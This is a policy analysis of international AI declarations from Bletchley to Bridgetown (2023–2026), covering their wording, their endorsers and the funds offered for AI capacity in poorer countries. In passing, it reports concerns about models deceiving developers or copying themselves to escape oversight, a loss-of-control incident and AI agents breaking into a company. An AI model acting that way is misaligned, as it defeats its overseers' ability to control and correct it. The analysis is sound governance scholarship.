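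Some poorer governments want to avoid constraints for their own reasons. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that, in practice, China's version of digital sovereignty means deferring to each state's control of information. A president who uses AI to watch the opposition would welcome a text that leaves every country free to choose its systems. Such a text would help the government and harm its citizens, regardless of what happens to frontier models.

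People in the Global South have noticed a further drawback to both powers' offers. Essam Sharaf, a former prime minister of Egypt, told a forum in Cairo that AI could make developing countries more dependent on outsiders for software, data and computing power, creating a new divide between North and South. His warning appeared in a Chinese state news report that otherwise praised China's approach, Global Times' *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026). In May 2026 Basu found that developing countries used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without adopting China's whole view of governance. Dozens of them have since joined China's organization, but Kenya's behaviour suggests that Basu's finding still holds.

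### Intent and effect

Showing that a state uses development language to avoid constraints would ideally require its instructions to negotiators, which are secret. An alternative is to look at what the state does once poorer countries' concerns have been addressed. The Finnish–Norwegian call comes close to such a test, because it addresses those countries' concern about access and several of their leaders endorsed it. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission supported it. If the United States and China had been holding back mainly to protect poorer countries, these endorsements should have made joining easier, but neither was among the supporters in late September.

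The two powers could have many other motives. Each may suspect that the other would cheat, or may not want foreign inspectors near models that its intelligence services use. An American official may believe that testing rules would slow down medical research. A state can have all these reasons for rejecting verification and still be sincere about training engineers in Lusaka. The evidence shows that concern for the poor does not fully explain the two powers' absence, but it does not show that the concern is fake.

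The effect of the language is easier to study, and it seems smaller than the argument requires. In the third of the four steps, negotiators give up obligations to win over poorer countries, but they had none to give up. Even the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which put safety first, were voluntary. In November 2026 the UN proposed a risk management framework that its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described as "not a treaty" and "not regulation". He wanted different countries to be able to use it to build their own safety systems. Texts on AI have stayed voluntary whether they were about safety or development, most likely because their sponsors wanted the United States and China to take part.

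The summits' main subject shifted from frontier risk to development between Bletchley and New Delhi. Diplomats who spend a year drafting language on access and investment are not using that time to work out how to verify a training run. This is a loss for the frontier-risk agenda, but its size depends on what would have happened otherwise. With the Trump administration in office, a summit in February 2026 devoted entirely to catastrophic risk would probably have produced either another weak text or one that the United States did not sign.

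Development language does seem to make it easier for powerful states to refuse constraints. After the New Delhi summit, the US government could point to a declaration on inclusive AI that it had endorsed, and China can point to an organization with 38 members. Both can answer a charge of irresponsibility this way without giving outsiders access to their laboratories. Nobody has measured how much this protects them from pressure at home or abroad, and President Trump appears to feel little need for such protection. It probably matters more to China, whose claim to lead the Global South depends on its reputation there.

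Poorer countries could learn more about powerful states' intentions by asking for safety measures themselves, because a supplier could hardly claim to be refusing them for the sake of the customer's development. Kenya or South Africa could propose that the Shanghai organization's Council require test results, in members' own languages, for any model one member supplies to another. If all 38 members had ratified and the minimum number attended, 18 votes would be enough to pass the proposal, and China could not block it alone. The organization has no inspectors to enforce such a decision, however. An importing government could also ask Washington for the findings of the auditors that American companies have promised to hire.

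## How declarations put safety and development in one text

A country that asks a supplier for test results is in a stronger position if the supplier's government has already endorsed testing in writing. Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments produced ten main texts on AI safety, AI for development or both, and some endorsed nearly all of them. How much they promised depends on the exact wording, which few people outside foreign ministries read closely.

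None of the ten texts is a treaty, but they differ in formal weight. A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to states, and the Assembly can also use one to direct the UN's own work. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of the wider Pact for the Future. In it they committed to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, and both now exist. Summit declarations have no standing organisation behind them. An appeal from individual leaders, like the Finnish–Norwegian call, is formally weaker still because a successor can ignore it.

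Diplomats show how much they are promising mainly by their choice of verb. If governments "resolve" or "commit" to do something, others can later ask whether they did it. If they "call for" or "encourage" something, they are usually asking somebody else to act. If they "welcome" a policy, they approve of it without promising to act. The General Assembly decided in 2001 that "take note" is neutral, and diplomats outside the UN tend to read it the same way.

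### Six drafting methods

Drafters have handled the two goals in six ways, and most texts use more than one.

- They link the goals without ranking them. Leaders in Seoul recognised safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", in the wording reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
- They present safety as a means to AI's benefits, as UN members did in resolution 78/265, on safe AI for sustainable development.
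- They add a clause on capacity building to a text about safety. The Bletchley governments did this.
- They give each goal its own chapter, as ministers did in Seoul the day after the leaders met.
- They attach a condition to safety measures. The signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call wanted stronger oversight that would not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.
- They leave one goal out. Governments in New Delhi wrote about access and growth and did not mention catastrophic risk.

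The Bletchley Declaration uses firmer language for AI safety than for development. In the version published by the UK government, governments "resolve" four times to pursue cooperation, research or dialogue on AI and its risks. On capacity building, they "welcome" policies that "could help" developing countries, but none promises such a policy. Even the commitment on frontier risks is qualified, since governments resolve to identify and understand them but to act on them only "as appropriate".

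The Bletchley clause on capacity building was also about using AI for growth. A country could take full advantage of the clause by training thousands of programmers and still have nobody able to test a model. The declaration covers both safety and capacity building but does not connect them.

Presenting safety as a means to AI's benefits connects it to development, because it builds in the argument that safety is a precondition for those benefits. The ten countries and the European Union that endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul added an annex on safety science, in which they said they wanted better evidence so that "ultimately" people around the world would share AI's benefits equitably. The leaders named none of the many steps between a safety test in London and a benefit to a patient in Kigali. This method also gives little support to a safety measure that offers a particular country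 no benefit. For example, a government that delays a useful model to prevent a disaster elsewhere cannot use such a sentence to justify the delay to its own hospitals.

### The texts compared

The table lists the ten texts in order of date. The column on verbs gives the strongest or most typical ones.

| Text | Catastrophic risk | Development | Verbs | Endorsers | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
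| Bletchley, November 2023 | Named: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | A clause on capacity building | "Resolve" on risk; "welcome" on capacity building | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Most of Africa and Latin America |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Not named; covers malicious or badly made AI and human rights | The purpose of safe AI | Mostly "encourages"; "calls upon" on human rights | General Assembly, without a vote | None |
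| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Not named; notes companies' duties on frontier AI | Closing AI divides, under "inclusivity" | "Call for", "aim", "strive" | 10 countries and the EU | China, India and every poorer country |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "Severe" risks, described in detail | A chapter on inclusivity | "Plan to" on risk; "committed to" on education | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil |
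| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Not covered | The whole text | "Encourages" | General Assembly, without a vote | None |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Not named; a panel to assess risks | Access and capacity building | "Commit to" | General Assembly, without a vote | Argentina dissociated itself from the wider pact |
| Paris, February 2025 | Not named; praise for the earlier safety summits | Access, as the first priority | "Affirm" on priorities; "note" on companies' safety promises | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom |
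| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not covered | Nearly the whole text | "Take note", "recognize" | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye, Pakistan |
| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | Loss of control and capability thresholds | A condition on access; evaluation for all regions | "Must", "call for" | 20 countries and the Commission president at launch; 32 states and the Commission by November | United States, China |
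| Bridgetown, November 2026 | Human control of frontier AI; a proposed risk framework | More investment in capacity | "Urge" | No signatures; over 250 participants | Does not apply |

Only the Bletchley text uses the word "catastrophic" when discussing risk. The leaders who signed the Finnish–Norwegian call asked for much more than the Bletchley governments did, but described the danger more mildly, as "serious risks", so stronger language about a danger does not necessarily come with stronger demands. By September 2026 the signatories could point to real incidents, so perhaps they felt less need for strong language.

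### Linked goals and separate chapters in Seoul

"Interrelated" is a convenient word because it applies both to goals that support each other and to goals that compete, for example for the same few specialists. A leader who thought safety had to come first and one who thought it slowed growth could both endorse the sentence.

The ministers' statement was more informative, with six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. In the safety section, ministers described models that could help armed groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They recognised that governments have a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the statement, which suggests that rich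 countries are not the only ones that take such risks seriously.

Ministers used firmer verbs for innovation and inclusivity than for safety. They were "committed" to four things, all in the chapters on innovation and inclusivity: an environment for innovation, resources for researchers, AI education, and advances in AI to help solve the world's greatest challenges. In the chapter on safety they mostly "recognize" and "affirm". But their promises on safety were easier to check. Nobody can say when a commitment to supporting "advancements in AI technologies" has been kept, whereas on safety the ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

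The UK government, which chaired the Seoul summit jointly with South Korea, made the safety promise sound firmer than it was. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations "commit to work together" on such risks, but the ministers' statement set out only a plan and an ambition. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement.

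The Paris statement, nine months later, contained no thresholds. Governments there praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and moved on to access, jobs and energy. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the summit as a turn to boosterism that revealed deep fractures in international AI governance. Some of the ministers may have kept working towards thresholds at home, but they produced no joint result by their shared deadline.

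Separate chapters make a missed promise like this easy to see, but they also let each ministry read its own pages and ignore the rest. The Seoul ministers usefully connected the chapters at one point by recognising that testing methods need to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. Testing in Hausa or Tagalog falls under both safety and development, so a government could have started with that.

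In the safety chapter, ministers recognised their role in managing risks from frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", a limit that has become more important since 2024. It leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and it left out the models that found the weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026.

### New Delhi without the word "safety"

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the final text of the New Delhi declaration and the full list of its endorsers. The declaration has seven thematic parts, one for each pillar of the summit, and the part closest to safety is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". The words "safe", "safety", "risk", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear anywhere in the declaration.

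Security and safety overlap, but for engineers security usually means mainly protecting a system from attackers, while safety means preventing the system from doing harm, including when nobody attacks it. A model that deceives its own developers could be secure against attackers and still be unsafe. The New Delhi governments thought it important to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI, and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. That passage contains nothing an official could cite to require a test before release.

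The omission did not lead the declaration to address present harms, although critics of the frontier-risk agenda say that agenda crowds them out. The declaration doesn't mention human rights, privacy, bias or discrimination either. At Bletchley, governments had listed all of these except discrimination, which they covered under fairness, and called it urgent to address them. A campaigner against biased credit scoring would therefore find more support in the Bletchley text, despite its focus on frontier risk.

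The declaration does little more for development than for safety. It mentions a charter for spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions, principles for retraining workers and several other tools. Governments "take note" of most of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two printed pages, and no tool has a stated budget, a deadline or a named government responsible for it. Some of the tools may still be useful. The Trusted AI Commons, for example, is meant to collect tests and technical resources that any country can adapt, and it could help a small ministry more than a grand promise would. Its value will depend on who maintains it, which the governments did not settle.

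Delegates settled almost all of the declaration's wording before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that the Council's secretariat sent to national officials on 10 February, nine days before the endorsement. Apart from the list of endorsers, the final text differs from it only in spelling, grammar and punctuation. Earlier drafts may have been stronger, but the ministers and executives who spoke in New Delhi that week did not weaken or improve the wording.

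The endorsers include rivals such as Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. Besides the 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor farmers, also endorsed the declaration. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text. Pakistan's absence probably has to do with its poor relations with India, the host, rather than with AI, and the same may be true of Türkiye's. The absences of South Africa and Nigeria are harder to explain, since both governments wanted much of what the declaration was about.

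### A condition in the Finnish–Norwegian call

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland is about 250 words long, so its ambiguities are easier to find. The signatories wrote that they had to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This condition limits how governments may pursue safety, which a clause welcoming capacity building does not do. Others can ask a government that supports a restriction whether it would widen that gap.

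The answer depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose 60% of people in rich countries and 15% of people in poorer ones use some AI tool, and a new safety rule takes it away from a fifth of the users in both groups. The shares fall to 48% and 12%. The gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to 36, and people in rich countries are still four times as likely to have the tool. The rule meets the condition by either measure, although some people in poorer countries have lost access. If the rule applied only to poorer countries, their share would fall to 12% while the share in rich countries stayed at 60%. The gap would grow to 48 points and the ratio to five, so the rule would not meet the condition.

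The condition therefore protects poorer countries against gatekeeping but not against a general slowdown. Pacing AI development could easily meet it, because the people who get new models first would lose the most at the start. The condition protects a country that mainly fears being left behind, but not one that mainly needs better AI doctors soon. It also doesn't require the gap to narrow, since the signatories asked only that it not grow.

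The condition also appears in the introduction, not among the three numbered requests. The closest request is for governments to ensure that countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, which would help those countries judge AI but not necessarily buy it.

The signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing before release, but did not say that they would pass laws to require it. A company could reasonably answer that its own protocol already makes testing mandatory for its staff. The signatories seem to have wanted more than this, since they also asked for independent evaluation and for an institution that could enable verification, but they only asked UN members to "explore" the institution.

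Governments can also accept strong wording more easily when the duty falls on somebody else. Most of the companies that the signatories addressed are American or Chinese, and neither the United States nor China signed. At Bletchley, by contrast, both countries accepted weaker language about companies in their own territory. The signatories' own duties under the call are to coordinate standards, share incident reports and help every region gain access to evaluation. Germany and Canada could begin on the last of these immediately, without US approval.

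*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes a newer declaration from a meeting in Paris on 9 November, where governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. By the Bridgetown summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed what President Emmanuel Macron calls the Paris Call for AI Security, allAfrica reports. Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. If governments did this, companies that rejected the voluntary text would face a practical penalty. The EU is probably a large enough market to insist on this condition, but Barbados could not do so alone.

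### Bridgetown and the proposed risk framework

The organisers of the Bridgetown summit planned no negotiated outcome, which avoided the usual bargaining over wording. They expected about 150 participants, according to Global Issues, but 谭 reports that more than 250 came from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. One part of the programme covered a framework for managing AI risks, and a separate roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. This split resembles the separate chapters in Seoul.

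In the Bridgetown Call to Action, 250 participants urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua, Mottley said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. No state formally endorsed either request, and neither is binding on states.

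The more lasting result could be the multilateral AI Risk Management Framework that António Guterres proposed there. He named six elements:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put the rest into practice

In the sixth element, capacity building means help with carrying out safety measures, whereas in the Bletchley clause it meant help with using AI for growth. A ministry that learned to run the common tests could still lack affordable AI, so the element does not cover everything that poorer countries asked for in New York.

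Independent oversight is the hardest element, and the phrase "independent evaluation and oversight" in Guterres's proposal can be read in two ways. His envoy described the framework as something countries could use to build national systems. On that reading, a Kenyan evaluator could refuse a model for Kenya's public hospitals but could not enter a laboratory in California. On the other reading, an international body would examine advanced models wherever companies build them, which would require the consent of the United States and China. Governments can support the proposal now without saying which reading they mean.

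Guterres wants member states to develop the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor will have to decide how much effort to put into a proposal that no government has formally adopted. Unlike the Finnish–Norwegian call, the framework does not include a body to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Guterres did ask for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so the framework's transparency element could grow into an incident-reporting system.

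Speakers at the summit disagreed about how fast AI should move. Guterres said that models must not develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety, but he did not say whose capacity he meant. Frontier companies would wait for decades if the poorest country had to be able to evaluate their models first, while a rule that required only the companies themselves to be able to control the models would do nothing for countries without evaluators. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. Microsoft would earn money from that spread, but his distinction is sensible because governments can slow the most advanced models and still help people use older ones. The joint texts would be clearer if their drafters had made the same distinction.

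### Agreement or postponement

Diplomats call wording that each side can read in its own way "constructive ambiguity." One way to test whether a joint text contains an agreement is to take a case in which safety and development conflict and ask what an official following the text should do.

Suppose a company finds that its new model refuses dangerous requests in English but often answers them in Swahili, and that fixing this will take six months. The company could release the model everywhere now, hold it back everywhere, or hold it back only in East Africa. The Seoul leaders' declaration describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated, which would not help a regulator in Nairobi choose among these options. The ministers' statement is slightly more useful because it supports testing in more languages, but it does not cover what should happen after a failed test. Nothing in the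 New Delhi declaration weighs against releasing the model immediately.

Under the Finnish–Norwegian call, holding the model back only in East Africa would be hard to defend because it would widen the gap in access. It would also achieve little, since an attacker in Berlin can write in Swahili. The call removes this one bad option, which the other texts do not, but it gives the company no rule for choosing between the other two.

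By this test, most of the joint wording postpones the choice, and the endorsements suggest the same. Of the 20 countries whose leaders or ministers signed the call at its launch, 16 had endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months earlier. These 16 governments thus supported one text that does not use the word "safety" and another that is almost entirely about safety. They were not necessarily inconsistent, because a government can want both goals and sign whatever is on offer. An endorsement of either text is therefore poor evidence of which goal a government would put first.

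The Bridgetown summit also produced three compatible results, and participants could leave with different ideas of which mattered most. Guterres presented the risk framework as the summit's main message, and both Xinhua and the UN's own news service led with it. According to Xinhua, the Call to Action asked for investment in the Global South. The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish–Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

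Postponing a decision can be useful. In 2024, UN members agreed to set up a panel to study the dangers of frontier AI, though they could not have agreed on how serious those dangers were. The panel has since examined a real loss of control and the gaps in testing across languages, so governments now have better evidence for the decision they put off. Agreeing on this process was more useful than another sentence about balance would have been. But postponement does more harm the faster the danger grows. Nearly three years passed after Bletchley before a large group of leaders asked for an institution that could verify what developers do. In that time, AI agents went from laboratory demonstrations to breaking into a company.

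Some of the agreement was real but did not last. In May 2024, the United States joined 26 other countries in describing severe risks and supporting outside evaluation. The wording was specific, and the ministers presumably meant it. A change of government in Washington then hurt the agreement's prospects more than any weakness in the drafting did. Clearer wording would not have prevented this, because a government free to abandon the agreement could do so however clearly it was written.

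### More endorsers and weaker duties

Declarations with more endorsers seem to contain weaker duties. The 28 countries at Bletchley resolved to cooperate on frontier risk, while the 90 in New Delhi took note of voluntary tools. When leaders asked for mandatory testing, only 20 countries supported them at first. This pattern is to be expected, because a sponsor who wants every government to sign has to remove whatever the most reluctant one dislikes.

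The need to win over particular governments, above all the United States and China, probably weakens texts more than the number of signatures does. The Seoul leaders were the smallest group of all, ten rich countries and the EU, yet their declaration was vaguer on risk than the one that 27 countries endorsed the next day. The Finnish–Norwegian call gained 12 states in two months without any cuts to its text, because the wording was already fixed and open for others to join, so there was no need to bargain with late arrivals.

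In Resolution 78/265, adopted without a vote, the UN General Assembly called on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. This demand is firmer than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. States could accept it because human rights law already bound most of them, the resolution did not cover military AI, and each state would judge its own systems without outside checks.

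These texts are also hard to compare because they date from different times. New Delhi had more endorsers than Bletchley, but it also had a different host and a different American administration, and it followed two years of heavy corporate investment in AI. Ten texts are too few to separate these causes. If India had proposed mandatory testing, it might have lost the United States and kept 80 others, or it might have lost most of the companies it hoped would build data centres.

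Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates all endorsed the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the New Delhi declaration, and were among the first signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call. Kenya is the only one that is not a high-income country. These eight governments have already supported joint research, thresholds for severe risk, shared testing tools and common reporting of incidents. They could agree on a date for each, and on who will pay for Kenya's evaluators, without waiting for another summit.

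## What has been offered to pay for both

A rich country that pays the salaries of Kenya's evaluators may want something in return. Under the usual proposal, countries without frontier AI accept safety rules, or support them at the UN, in exchange for access to AI, money, help with testing or votes on the rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for such agreements, includes shared AI resources among the incentives that could persuade states behind the frontier to join. One of the proposals would also penalize states without a certificate by requiring certified states to restrict trade in AI products with them.

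It is less clear what poorer countries would give. Malawi would give up nothing today by promising not to train dangerous models, because it could not train one anyway. The companies that could train one are mostly in the United States and China, so those two governments would have to accept the most important limits. Other countries can offer votes, incident reports, help against chip smuggling and a refusal to buy from developers that reject testing. A refusal by India or Brazil would matter far more to a company than one by Barbados. If governments paid only for useful support, the poorest countries would get the least, so the case for paying them also has to rest on development.

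### Forms of benefit sharing

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish these deliberate efforts from the passive spread of products through markets, which is how ChatGPT reached middle-income countries within months.

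Dennis and colleagues describe three forms, and the examples in the table are theirs.

| What countries share | Examples | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods | Electricity, engineers and a supplier whose government permits the transfer | Equipment stands idle, or a reckless developer uses it |
| Access | Applications, paid connections to a company's model, open models | Internet access, local testing and a promise of continued service | The supplier withdraws, or criminals misuse the model |
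| Proceeds | Cash transfers, shares in AI companies, a development fund | Profits or tax revenue, and a law or contract that makes somebody pay | Payments stop, or officials keep the money |

The best form of sharing depends on the aim. A country that wants to depend less on foreigners needs inputs, while a health ministry that only wants better diagnoses may need only access. Sharing proceeds adds least to catastrophic risk, because it does not give anyone a dangerous model, but the money can arrive very late. Under a windfall clause, for example, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large, and owes nothing until then.

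Dennis and colleagues also set out five problems with benefit sharing. It may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, or impossible because the main parties want different things. It may increase risk by spreading dangerous capabilities or intensifying an AI race. Frontier states may hold back what they consider strategic, as the United States does with chips. A powerful state may also use the benefits to coerce a weaker one.

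The last problem is hard to separate from the bargain itself. Dennis and colleagues suggest that tying access to compliance with safety protocols could bring states into an agreement. This requires someone who can cut off a country that breaks the rules, and whoever has that power over safety could also use it over a UN vote. One remedy is to publish the conditions and let a body in which recipients have votes decide whether a country has met them. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), an advice paper for the G7, proposes binding access rights and clauses guaranteeing continuity of service. Either would have helped foreign customers in June 2026, when a single American order cut them off.

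Researchers have proposed larger institutions too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or build AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. It would need either technology from frontier companies or a great deal of money to do without them. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues tried to balance wider access against safety, and found that existing AI governance had no systematic mechanism for sharing AI's benefits.

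Dennis and colleagues advise donors to begin with low-risk measures, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications that serve the Sustainable Development Goals. This is sensible, but such projects are ordinary aid that needs no safety promise from the recipient. Once a donor has paid for them, it can't use them to obtain one.

### The offers on the table

The table gives the main current offers as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

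| Offer | Sponsor | Sum promised | Sum paid | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | UN Secretary-General | Target of $3bn; no pledges announced | None | Proposed |
| Regional computing pools | Participants at Bridgetown | None named | None | Proposed |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | AI companies, with the Indian government | None; the companies promise data and testing | Does not apply | Voluntary since February 2026 |
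| Network of safety institutes | Member governments | No set sum for poorer members | Does not apply | Working, with Kenya as a member |
| Digital Cooperation Fund | Governments and foundations | $8.6m | Part, at least | Running since 2023 |
| Programme for equitable AI | Gates Foundation | $1bn | No figure yet | Announced in September 2026 |

The Gates Foundation, a private foundation, made the only offer in the table with a sum in the billions and an identified payer. Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* (2026) links the commitment to the aim of narrowing gaps between the richest and poorest people. The money is for development, and recipient governments do not have to support anything at the UN to benefit from it.

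The US government has also made offers. According to *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Kratsios used the New Delhi summit to announce an AI programme within the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, and new World Bank funding for countries to buy AI systems. Both fit the US aim of spreading American technology.

### The Global Fund

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members asked for proposals for voluntary financing options, with an emphasis on private and philanthropic money (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). The request therefore excluded any fund that governments would have to pay into.

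Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" countries at tier 0 to the developers of large models at tier 4. The Fund would mainly help tier 0 countries reach tier 1, where a country typically has a national AI strategy, some computing power in a university or ministry, a small group of specialists and a few trial projects. Many are far from tier 1, since 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

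An initial $1 billion to $3 billion could take a first group of countries to tier 1 in two to four years. The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Split equally among them, the money would come to between $11 million and $33 million each, enough for training, data and a modest computing cluster but not for a large data centre.

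Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would share a steering committee, and independent experts would assess the projects. The Fund would pay as countries reached milestones in AI capacity. Its model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion a year. Voluntary contributions can therefore reach the necessary scale, though donors to that fund could count lives saved, which is a more moving result than a national AI strategy.

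The more inventive ways to raise money look harder. In one, technology platforms would voluntarily donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require between $6 trillion and $30 trillion in transactions. Guterres cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take over 20 years.

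Another idea is to issue bonds against future donations, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years. But investors buy them because donor governments have signed legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. An AI fund would need similar pledges before it could borrow.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the Fund's target at $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). That is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion. He also asked for common safety measures in the same speech, but neither request depends on the other in the account given in UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. In July, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking for the Fund to be created (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).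 allAfrica described it as a proposal on 23 November, five weeks before Guterres was due to leave office.

The target looks difficult to reach, judging by commitments to an existing UN fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund. Its report *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) says twelve governments and foundations have committed $8.6 million since 2023. The new target is about 350 times as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the older fund mostly pays for coordination and advice, which need far less money than computing does.

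Larger funding announcements are not necessarily more reliable. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for the continent. The United Nations reviewed the announcements of that period and found that several had no stated source of money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere could still go without support. Barbados, a small country outside Africa, therefore has good reason to prefer a global fund.

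### Computing pools

At Bridgetown, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Xinhua's report on the proposal gives no sum, site or sponsor. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had already recommended regional centres with shared computing, multilingual data and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. It also recommended a common framework for testing frontier models, so the package would have covered both agendas.

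A pool might cost less than people expect. In Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, Shikoh Gitau estimates that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year and has access to only 5% of that. Fewer than 300 chips running day and night would supply all 2.5 million hours, well under the roughly 1,700 chips that the withdrawn American export rule would have exempted from a country's limit. Renting the missing 95% at an illustrative $3 an hour would cost about $7 million a year.

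This figure is probably far too low for the long run. People who have never had computing power don't plan projects around it, so demand would grow once a pool opened. Hospitals that rely on AI every day would also need much more computing power than researchers do. Still, the figure suggests that a first pool could open for a tiny fraction of $3 billion.

The harder problems are keeping the chips in use and deciding who controls them. In the same discussion, Martin Tisné warned against "white elephant" data centres that go underused, and wanted more investment in open-source tools and data. A pool needs reliable power, engineers, and rules about who goes first when a university in Accra and a ministry in Lomé want the chips at the same time. The host country could also cut off its neighbours in a dispute. Members could reduce that risk by placing the chips in two countries and agreeing in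 advance on each member's share.

Pools also carry a safety risk that school laptops do not. A few hundred chips cannot train a frontier model, but somebody could use them to adapt an open one and strip out its safeguards. The managers could keep records of large jobs and ask who ran them. Inspectors would one day have to do the same at frontier companies on a larger scale, so this would be useful training.

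### What companies promised in New Delhi

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments offer information and better testing instead of money. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

The first commitment, to publish combined usage data, should help governments see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. A labour ministry could learn, for example, that accountants in its country use AI every day and farmers hardly ever do. But the companies choose how to combine the data, so the ministry could not check the figures.

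The second commitment, on evaluation across languages and cultures, serves both agendas. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it a massive step forward but note that it is not binding. They also point out that current tests are poor. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of tests, and developers often translate English questions, which can miss what local patients ask. An Indian clinic would learn very little about how a model handles tuberculosis from a translated health test written for a country with little of the disease.

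A better method starts with the people who will use the system. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built a set of tests called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who knew which words patients use for their symptoms and how long an answer they will read. Bhatia and colleagues want four things that the pledge leaves out: such local experts running evaluations as well as advising on them, evaluators who are independent of the companies, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and regular publication of results.

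The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* also calls for stronger implementation of the commitments. Each company could start by publishing the languages it tested, the number of questions in each, and the rate of unsafe answers, which would reveal whether it had tested only Hindi and Spanish, for example. In September 2026, CODI, a coalition that works on language barriers online, joined the Gates Foundation's language project and asked developers to test in languages with little digital text.

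### Seats in the network of safety institutes

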